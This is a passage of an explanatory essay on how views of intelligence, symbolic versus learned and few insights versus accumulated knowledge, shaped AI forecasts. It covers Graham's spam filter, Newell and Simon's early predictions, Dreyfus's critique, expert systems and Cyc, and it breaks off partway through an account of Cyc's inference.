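# Conceptions of intelligence and the AI forecasts that rest on them

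## How an idea of intelligence becomes a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and engineering of machines that do what people do by thinking, such as using language, recognising things and solving problems. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the mid-1950s, and many have aimed from the start to build a machine as capable as a person. Such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary.

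Forecasts of its arrival vary much more. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the forecasts put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after they were made.

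Some of this scatter arises because forecasters disagree about what the machine would have to be. A conception of intelligence is a view, often unstated, of what intelligence consists of and what produces it. People with different conceptions can look at the same program and disagree about what it lacks, and so about how long the missing parts will take to build. Armstrong and colleagues recommend uncovering these assumptions, because experts who leave them unstated tend to argue past each other.

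### One task, done two ways

The oldest division in the field is over how a program gets its abilities. In symbolic AI, people build the program from explicit, human-readable symbols and rules for manipulating them. In learned AI, the abilities come from adjusting a model to data or experience. Spam filtering is a small enough task to show both approaches, and the programmer Paul Graham tried each and reported the results in *A Plan for Spam* (2002).

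He first spent about six months writing rules by hand. A rule might look for a message that opens with "Dear Friend", or for a subject line all in capitals. Simple rules did surprisingly well. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages wrongly marked as spam). But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they produced more false positives.

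Then he tried counting. His program went through about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones and recorded how often each word occurred in each pile. Suppose a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G good ones. The program gave it this probability of indicating spam:

p = (b/B) / (2g/G + b/B)

The 2 tilts the result towards innocence, since losing a real message is worse than seeing a bad one. A word that occurs 40 times in the spam and twice in the good mail gets 0.91. For each new message the program picked the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from a neutral 0.5, and combined them:

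P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

The filter marked a message as spam if its probability of being spam was above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" indicated spam with a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" with 0.99, so a message with both words and no other evidence scored 0.9997. The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and marked no legitimate mail as spam. Graham also found clues in the word counts that he had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

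These figures come from Graham's own mail, and the method had the weaknesses of that data. One spam got through because it happened to contain "perl" and "python", programming languages that Graham's friends wrote to him about. He thought the hand-written rules were right in many details but lacked any disciplined way of combining evidence.

The example also shows the difference between architecture, the general design by which a mind or program learns and thinks, and content, the knowledge, skills and habits it has stored. The architecture of Graham's second filter is two formulas and a few settings, which he wrote and tuned by trial and error. Its content is a long table of word probabilities, which he did not write. He had to supply both the architecture and the content for his first filter.

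A neural network takes learning further. It is a program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths of the connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, adds them up and passes on a result. To train a network on spam, a programmer feeds it a message, compares its output with the right answer, and has the computer slightly adjust every strength in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this for thousands of messages. Graham's formula is close to a single unit, because in logarithms it becomes a sum to which a word with spam probability p contributes log(p/(1 − p)). Several layers of units can also learn how combinations of words matter. "Offers" had a probability of 0.96 in Graham's mail, but he expected "special offers" to be stronger evidence and "this approach offers" to be hardly any. His filter would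 have needed new code to treat word pairs, whereas a layered network can learn them from examples.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. It doesn't have to be built specifically to detect spam. A user can paste in a message and ask whether it is spam, and the model will usually give a sensible answer because its training text contained plenty of spam and writing about spam. The same model can translate a letter or write a program. Because of this breadth, people ask whether language models could lead to AGI, which nobody asked about Graham's filter.

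### From conception to date

The reasoning that leads from a view of intelligence to a forecast has to answer five questions, even where the forecaster skips some of them aloud:

1. What is intelligence?
2. What do present systems therefore lack?
3. What would supply it: new ideas, hand-written knowledge, compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system), or experience?
4. How fast does that supply grow?
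5. When, then, does human-level AI arrive, and how abruptly?

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a short text for laymen, John McCarthy (2007), one of the field's founders, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought it involved many mechanisms, some of which researchers understood well enough to program, and that machines lacked the ones nobody yet understood. In his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, because it depended on new fundamental ideas. In a set of lecture slides, he offered "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also said in the slides that it would not be enough to have computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural networks, or more hand-written facts in Cyc, a project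 to write down common sense for machines.

Suppose instead that intelligence comes from learning and that a lack of compute is holding AI back. A forecaster can then look up how fast compute has grown, extrapolate the trend and estimate the year when there will be enough. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of progress "grind", meaning hard work and resources applied with confidence that they will be enough. People can often predict grind quite well, but it is harder to predict "insight", such as when someone will find the idea that settles the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture open since the nineteenth century.

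Armstrong and colleagues point out that someone who uses the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive still relies on a personal judgement that a certain amount of power will produce it. That judgement may be a guess even if the trend is solid, so naming a year does not make the compute forecast more trustworthy.

*"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, by Humphrys Computing, lists other things AI may lack, including faster machines, bigger networks, more data, and more time, since a machine may need a twenty-year childhood as people do. These grow at very different rates. Companies with hundreds of millions to spend have already trained their machines on a large part of the internet, but it is much less clear what would count as giving a machine a childhood.

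Forecasters can also agree on the data and still disagree about the rate. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth leading to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, while Modis sees the steep middle of an S-curve that will level off. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about timing. Past data alone can hardly settle this, since the two curves look much alike until the S-curve bends. S-curve forecasts have also been wrong. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

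Other forecasts start from a mistaken view of what present systems lack. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review by a grant-making organisation, quotes an account of young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s who believed that the essence of great chess was the core of human intellect. If so, progress in chess would be progress towards AGI. Machines did reach grandmaster level, but by McCarthy's account they relied on a great deal of calculation and few of the mechanisms that a human player uses. The researchers' belief assumes that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, which is the first of four fallacies that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists alongside past predictions in her lecture slides (Mitchell, 2022).

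Claims of this sort can be tested. In 2007 McCarthy blamed the weakness of Go programs on their lacking the human habit of dividing the board into smaller fights and then working out how they interact. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with neural networks and search, though nobody had programmed that habit into it. One can conclude that his diagnosis was wrong, or that combining learning with search was the sort of new idea he was asking for. The second reading shows how loosely people use the word "idea".

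### Two questions that look like one

Whether AI should be symbolic or learned is a question about how machines acquire their abilities. A separate question is how much is left to discover. On the few-insights view, a small number of discoveries about architecture separates present AI from human-level AI. On the accumulated-knowledge view, intelligence rests mainly on a large stock of content and many small improvements. In the 1970s, researchers who agreed that AI should be symbolic already disagreed about how much was left to discover. Roger Schank divided them into "neats", who wanted one formal principle, and "scruffies", who expected a great many unrelated pieces.

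McCarthy worked with symbols and expected progress to depend on a few insights. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc, also worked with symbols but drew the opposite lesson. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who sums up that lesson as "architecture is overrated". On this view, programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so people must write knowledge in by hand until the programs can read and learn for themselves. Among those who work with learned systems, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects human-level AI to need networks of a new design that form a model of the physical world. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the language model GPT-4 as improving on its predecessor through a great many small improvements rather than one big one.

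| | Few insights about architecture | Accumulated knowledge and small improvements |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic AI** | McCarthy: logic, plus fundamental ideas that nobody has yet had | Lenat: a vast store of hand-written common sense |
| **Learned AI** | LeCun: neural networks of a new design | Altman on GPT-4: many small gains that add up |

The top row is fairly secure, but the bottom row is open to argument. LeCun expects a machine to learn most of what it knows, so he is on the left only because of what he thinks is missing now. Altman was describing one product, not intelligence in general, and other observers attribute most of GPT-4's advantage to using more compute on a simple design.

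Hanson is even harder to place, although he took the accumulated-knowledge side in his book-length debate with Yudkowsky. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. One reader, commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, argued that Hanson's model implied that deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks) could not work, since each skill would need its own engineering. If so, Hanson belongs beside Lenat. But someone could accept everything he says about tools and still expect a network to learn them all from data.

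### Date, speed and concentration

Forecasts about AGI can differ on when it will arrive, how fast the final stretch will be, and whether progress will be concentrated in one project or spread over many. Hanson unexpectedly combines a possibly distant start with a fast transition. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as putting the start of a great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". Yet he expects the transition itself to last about a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. He also expects no single invention to dominate, because innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy.

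McCarthy named no date, but he thought an AI might one day raise itself to higher and higher levels by thinking about AI. Later literature uses the term "intelligence explosion" for a self-sustaining version of this process, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. A person can be confident that such an explosion would be quick while having no idea when it would begin.

A conception of intelligence influences forecasts of how quickly AI will advance and how concentrated it will be among developers. If only one insight is missing, whoever finds it might soon pull far ahead. If a large amount of content is missing, no single discovery will be enough, and many contributors are likely to share in the work. These are only tendencies, because everyone will soon have the insight if its discoverer publishes it, and one very rich company could accumulate content faster than all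 its rivals.

The three kinds of claim also differ in how easy they are to check. A predicted date can be checked once it passes. Claims about the final stretch are usually conditional (if a machine reaches this level, the rest follows within a year), so nobody can check them until the condition is met.

### What else moves a forecast

McCarthy's career shows that a conception of intelligence does little by itself to determine a forecast. In their proposal for the 1955–56 Dartmouth project, he and three colleagues wrote that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs", as quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. McCarthy gave the same diagnosis in 2007, but by then he had changed his estimate of how quickly the ideas would come. The proposal had predicted a significant advance on at least one of its problems in a single summer, and Hans Moravec,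 cited by Coefficient Giving, claims that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

Money also matters because it pays for compute, data and researchers, and forecasts affect funding. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in imminent, transformative AI creates pressure to build it first, so a confident forecast may help bring about what it predicts.

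Forecasters who agree about what machines will be able to do can still give dates many years apart for human-level AI, because they define it differently. Fisher and Severini deliberately use a loose definition, AI that matches or surpasses people "across a range of different tasks". Other writers require nearly all tasks, or physical work too. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and whether he was right depends heavily on the definition. Some people doubt that human level is a single threshold at all. Intelligence realism holds that intelligence is one universal capacity on which different systems can be compared, while intelligence pluralism holds that it is many context-bound capacities with no common measure. A pluralist may therefore regard "human-level" as a badly formed target.

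Finally, building a capable machine does not by itself change the economy. Many of the economists whom Fisher and Severini survey treat AI as a general-purpose technology that has to spread through one industry after another, and slow innovation in one sector can hold back the others that depend on it. One study they cite estimates that the productivity of research halves about every thirteen years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects modest effects, declined to forecast more than ten years ahead. Someone could fully share LeCun's or Altman's picture of intelligence and still agree with Acemoglu about economic growth over the next decade.

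## Intelligence as symbol manipulation, and the early predictions

The people who built symbolic AI in the 1950s had a theory of why it should work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Cliff Shaw, gave the theory its best-known form in 1975, when they received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describes a "physical symbol system", a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns, such as states of a computer's memory), arranges them into larger structures called expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can designate an object, which means the system can use it to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on the object. It can also designate a process, which the system can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes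 close to fitting this description.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, with the same scope as a human being's. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. One claim could be true without the other. If brains turned out to think by some other means, symbols would not be necessary for intelligence, but a symbolic machine might still be intelligent.

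Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was the growing number of programs that performed tasks calling for intelligence. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems and then wrote programs that went through similar steps.

A neural network shows how loose the definition is. The computer that runs the network is a symbol system, but the network's abilities lie in connection strengths that nobody wrote and that seldom individually represent anything a person could name. Newell and Simon could have claimed an intelligent network as a success for symbol systems in the broad sense, though hardly for their own research programme, in which people wrote the symbols and the rules.

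Simon still held this view when Creative Computing (1983) reported him as saying that a system able to process symbols can think, "with appropriate programming". On this view, how long AI would take depended on how hard the programming was.

### The General Problem Solver at work

Newell and Simon also hypothesized that symbol systems solve problems by search. The system generates a possible solution, tests it, and keeps modifying it until it passes. Their General Problem Solver, from about 1957, guided its search by means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference, and applied an operation that reduces that kind of difference.

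Their lecture illustrates the method with the equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, where the goal is an expression of the form "X = some number". Comparing the equation with this goal shows an unwanted 2X on the right, and subtracting it from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 15. The next difference is the unwanted 3 on the left, and subtracting it from both sides gives 3X = 12. Dividing both sides by the remaining 3 gives X = 4.

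Most puzzles are less obliging, because something stands in the way of the operation one wants. The program then has to treat removing the obstacle as a smaller problem of its own. The Tower of Hanoi is a good example. Three discs (small, medium and large) sit in a pile on the left-hand peg of three, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the pile to the right-hand peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a disc on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis goes like this:

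1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. Two discs lie on top of it, so the program adopts a new goal of getting the medium disc to the middle peg.
2. The small disc is in the way of that. The program moves the small disc to the right-hand peg, then the medium disc to the middle.
3. Now the small disc occupies the peg that the large disc needs. The program puts the small disc on top of the medium one and moves the large disc to the right-hand peg.
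4. The medium disc is now the largest one out of place, with the small disc on top of it. The program moves the small disc to the left, the medium disc to the right, and the small disc on top.

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. But a person must first tell the program what counts as a difference, which differences matter most and which operations reduce them. Newell and Simon admitted in 1975 that it was still an open research question how a system could set up a problem this way for itself.

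### From a working program to a ten-year forecast

In 1957 Simon gave operations researchers a talk he had written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts from the version published in 1958. Simon and Newell granted that computers had so far handled mainly well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's work, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, is ill-structured. But they believed they now had the elements of a theory of how people solve ill-structured problems, and that they could program a computer to do the same.

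Herbert Simon and Allen Newell warned that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and their own program found proofs of theorems in logic. Other programs designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or composed music in the style of Palestrina. From this they concluded that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that within "a visible future" these machines would handle the whole range of problems that the human mind can.

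On their conception of intelligence, it made sense to draw such a large conclusion from such a short list. If thinking is a search through symbols, and a program already does it, then the remaining work is more of the same. Simon (1973) stated this premise outright, writing that there was "no reason to think that new and hitherto unknown types of problem solving processes" were needed for ill-structured problems. In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon attributed the rate of progress mainly to the field's modest resources and the labour of building each new system. Such work might take a decade or two, but there was no obvious reason for it to take a century.

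Under the hypothesis, people "can" organise a machine to be intelligent, but doing so could take any length of time. Forecasts that it would happen soon also depended on the premise that the methods already known would work for everything else.

These are the main predictions of the period, with how each turned out:

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late |
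| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Wrong. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, though people had posed it |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Not clearly scorable, as it names no critics and no test |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: most theories in psychology are computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | 1967 | Wrong for "most", though such theories led in parts of the field by 1975 |
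| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines bring about an explosive development in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", or roughly 1992 to 1997 | Wrong |

The fourth prediction often appears in shortened form. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording, which is easier to satisfy because it also covers statements about "the characteristics of computer programs." The talk drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* that would-be prophets should follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Bellman thought their predictions incorrect,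 irresponsible and sensationalist.

Simon never withdrew the four predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That is defensible as a judgement about direction, since Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion the year before, but not about timing, because the chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten.

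People usually date Simon's "any work" prediction to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Coefficient Giving's 2016 study of past forecasts, traced it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving others face to face. This context softens the prediction less than it might seem, because comparative advantage would determine which jobs were profitable to automate even if machines could do all of them. Simon said that machines would be "technologically" able to do every job, and by 1980 they could not.

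Marvin Minsky of MIT was more careful in 1961, when he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. The most extreme prediction attributed to him comes from Darrach (1970), a *Life* magazine article that quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser finds the article unreliable on other points too. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and credits the Stanford robot Shakey with abilities far beyond those it had.

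The mathematician I. J. Good reached an equally short forecast from a different starting point. He supposed that someone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could, at many times the expense, build one equal to a human baby, and for a little more, one equal to the baby Newton. People could then educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, at a cost of between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Good was thinking about brains and evolution rather than search through symbols, so the symbolic conception was not the only source of the optimism of the time.

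### Combinatorial explosion

The known methods did not carry over as hoped, in large part because the number of move sequences a program must search grows so quickly with each move it looks ahead. If each situation offers B possible moves and a program looks D moves ahead, it has to consider about B^D sequences. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means considering about 1.5 million sequences, which is near the upper end of what Newell and Simon reported for chess programs in 1975. Looking six moves ahead means 1.8 billion sequences, and ten means nearly 3 quadrillion. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would finish the six-move search in half an hour and the ten-move search in 87 years.

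Faster machines help little with this. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Going from four moves to eight multiplies the work by 1.5 million, so a program that does well on a small problem may be nowhere near solving one that looks only twice as hard.

Much of Newell and Simon's lecture is about how to avoid an explosion in the number of branches to search. Methods such as means-ends analysis cut the number, though usually they only postpone the explosion. Newell and Simon reported that chess grandmasters do much better, seldom exploring more than a hundred branches, which is roughly three moves at each of four steps (3⁴ = 81). They inferred that brute force was a much less promising way to play good chess than it had once seemed. Their chess prediction came true when Deep Blue won, but it won with an enormous amount of search,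 so they had been too pessimistic about brute force.

According to *Allen Newell* (1997), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, Newell worked increasingly on the limitations that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on them when he published his last book in 1990.

### McCarthy and the ideas nobody could date

John McCarthy agreed with Newell and Simon that AI should be symbolic, but in 1977 a journalist quoted him as saying that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years.

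Reporters published several versions of that range. A 1978 article applied it to domestic robots, and in 1981 Minsky quoted McCarthy as saying four to 400 years. Coefficient Giving found none of these reports earlier than 1977. But McCarthy gave the range himself in his lecture slides, quoted in the previous section.

McCarthy may not have thought so from the start. In 1961 he told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's doubts about computers rested on a general picture that was "almost completely false". At a conference in 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that the young McCarthy was about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky.

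McCarthy's range of "five to 500 years" is hard to test, because once 1982 had passed without human-level AI, nothing could contradict it until 2477. But he never claimed to know the date, because he thought important ideas were missing, and that view held up better over the following decades than Simon's confidence that none were.

### How general was the optimism?

Muehlhauser read histories of AI for Coefficient Giving and tracked down the predictions in their original context. He found that most early AI publications gave no timeline for human-level AI, although the whole field is often said to have expected it within twenty years. The famous predictions come from a handful of people, and researchers with doubts had less reason to publish a date. Hype did peak from about 1956 to 1973. The next wave, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which are programs that hold a specialist's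 rules, rather than human-level AI.

Prominent doubters included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had taken part in the Dartmouth project. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Such a computer resembles a neural network, and Shannon thought people might find it very difficult to invent. He expected remarkable advances from programs like Newell and Simon's within ten or twenty years, but in 1963 he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

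Pierce was even more sceptical. When Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Minsky even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

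The only survey from the period dates from 1972, when researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Only about 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Some of the early hopes had faded by then, so the survey can't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

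Muehlhauser calls his 2016 retrospective study incomplete and unsystematic, but it supports a narrower version of the usual story, in which the leaders of the early symbolic projects were strongly optimistic and the computer scientists around them were much less so. Shannon and Simon also fit the idea that conceptions influence forecasts. Simon thought the right kind of program already existed and expected a short wait. Shannon thought a different kind of machine might be necessary and expected the wait to be long.

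### Dreyfus and the first step

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, was the most substantial critic of early AI. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. In the report he described a pattern in which AI projects succeeded quickly on simple tasks and then stalled. He thought this happened because people do things that step-by-step search does not. A chess player zeroes in on the interesting part of the board without counting through the alternatives. People also distinguish what is essential to a problem from what is incidental, and use context to interpret ambiguous sentences.

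Dreyfus also objected to how researchers measured progress. By their standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards reaching the moon. By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was using the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success leads towards the goal, and it blamed the combinatorial explosion for the trouble researchers had with the next step.

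In his 1972 book, Dreyfus rejected the underlying assumptions that the mind works by applying rules to symbols and that people could write down all their knowledge as explicit facts. He argued that human understanding depends on having a body with needs and being in a familiar situation, and that no list of facts can replace this.

Some AI researchers responded to Dreyfus with ridicule. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a reply subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, and in 1967 an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus. He answered that he had described the weak programs of 1965 and had never said that a computer could not play good chess. Coefficient Giving found that AI researchers hardly responded to his arguments and often misrepresented them when they did.

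Newell and Simon's lecture contains a better reply to Dreyfus, although they don't name him there. They noted that some people rejected their hypothesis on philosophical grounds, but they insisted that only evidence could settle the matter. They added that nobody had offered a rival account specific enough to show how it would produce intelligent behaviour. This was a fair challenge to Dreyfus, who could say what the programs lacked but had no design for a machine that would supply it.

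Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he did not set out his detailed case for that verdict. He also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the symbolic way. Learned systems now recognise patterns and handle ambiguous language on ordinary digital computers, so Dreyfus's critique has held up well as an objection to symbolic AI but not to computers in general.

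The tree-climbing charge is also limited, because it shows that an early success may lead nowhere but not which successes do. The chess programs of the 1950s did lead to Deep Blue, which still worked by searching through moves, but that line of work did not extend beyond chess.

By 1975 Newell and Simon had moved much closer to Dreyfus on one point. In their lecture, they describe a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares, and ask whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover it exactly. A program could try every arrangement, but a person may see that it is impossible, because both missing corners are the same colour and every tile covers one square of each colour. Newell and Simon called the question of how a machine could find such a way of looking at a problem "largely unexplored territory".

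Newell and Simon accepted that chess masters rely heavily on recognition, and estimated that master-level play needs about 50,000 stored patterns. Dreyfus saw this kind of skill as evidence that experts were not manipulating symbols at all, while Newell and Simon thought it meant that a symbol system would need far more knowledge in memory than the early programs had.

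## Hand-written knowledge as the missing ingredient

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon's, came to believe that a program benefits more from a large store of knowledge than from clever methods of reasoning. He based this belief on expert systems, which he and his colleagues at Stanford began building in the 1960s from rules such as "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Douglas Lenat carried the idea much further with Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand that he directed for almost forty years.

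### What expert systems showed

The first of these programs, Dendral, worked out the structure of molecules. A formula such as C₂₀H₄₃N says which atoms a molecule contains but not how they join up, and they could join up in millions of ways. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, report how many candidate structures remained for this formula as Dendral's builders added more knowledge:

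| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra, which show the weights of a molecule's fragments | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data, which show how atoms are placed | 1 |

The first principles removed only about 16% of the remaining candidates, while the NMR rules removed all but one of more than a million. That last step was partly due to the NMR instrument, which supplied new data as well as a use for new rules. But the table does show a way around the combinatorial explosion that had defeated earlier programs. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that one could speed up a blind search 43 million times by waiting, perhaps until 1995, for a machine with 43 million processors,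 or by talking to some chemists in 1965.

Later expert systems reasoned in very simple ways. Mycin, which advised doctors on infections, took each possible conclusion and worked backwards through every rule that might support it. R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1981 to configure its computers, ran its rules forwards from the facts. Their builders therefore concluded that the programs' skill came from the rules. For many useful tasks, a program needed only 50 to 1,000 rules to perform as well as an ordinary practitioner, and about as many again to come close to an expert.

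Lenat and Feigenbaum called this the knowledge principle. It holds that a system performs a task at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They added a bolder hypothesis, that intelligence requires no sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. They thought people already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, so knowledge was the bottleneck. This strong form of the accumulated-knowledge view directly contradicts McCarthy, who thought fundamental ideas were missing.

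Expert systems were good evidence for the principle on narrow tasks but weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because companies built them for jobs that a few hundred rules could cover.

### From expertise to common sense

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on problems outside their rules. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. If someone accidentally drilled a hole through the base of a milling machine, a factory worker would see that the machine could still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program could not adapt because it had no description of the machine at that level of detail.

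Lenat and Feigenbaum's breadth hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or finding an analogy in a distant field. For example, an engineer faced with an unfamiliar circuit may apply general principles of electronics, look for the electrical equivalent of a leak, or switch the circuit off and on.

Lenat's belief came partly from his experience with his own programs. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered a good deal of elementary mathematics, then stopped finding anything worthwhile. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it too eventually stopped making progress. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs had started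 with too little knowledge of the world.

Reading, the obvious way for a program to acquire knowledge, itself depends on common sense. In "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", grammar does not settle who was flying. A reader needs to know that statues stay put and that people travel by air. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore thought a program had to know a great deal before it could learn much from text, and that the only solution was for people to write the first large stock of knowledge by hand.

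They considered the evidence overwhelming for the knowledge principle, strong for the breadth hypothesis, and only moderate for the plan they based on both.

### How a fact goes into Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described their plan to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They were mainly interested in what each article left out because its author assumed every reader knew it. An article on coke, the fuel, explains that industry uses it to turn ore into metal but leaves out that the metal must be worth more than the coke and ore together for the process to be worthwhile. The team were surprised by how much of the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

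A person entering a fact into Cyc first had to decide exactly what it meant. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings for the statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, such as that the wings are short in absolute terms, compared with the wings of other water birds, or compared with the rest of the grebe. In the article, the statement meant that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than a typical water bird's. Cyc needed a separate relation for each meaning.

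Next came the translation into logic. In simplified form, "Napoleon died on St Helena in 1821" becomes four assertions about an event:

- isa (Event1, Death)
- subject (Event1, Napoleon)
- place (Event1, StHelena)
- date (Event1, 1821)

Treating the death as a thing in its own right lets people add facts about it later, such as its cause, without redefining "died".

The inference engine is the part of Cyc that combines assertions to reach conclusions nobody entered. Lenat and colleagues' test case was a pair of sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Suppose a user asks whether Wellington outlived Napoleon. The engine looks for a rule that would answer the question, then for rules or facts that would satisfy that rule's conditions:

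1. One person outlives another if he is alive after the other's death. The engine therefore has to establish that Wellington was alive after Napoleon died.
2. People react to an event only if they are conscious of it. Wellington was saddened by the death, so he was conscious of it.
3. To be conscious of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it.
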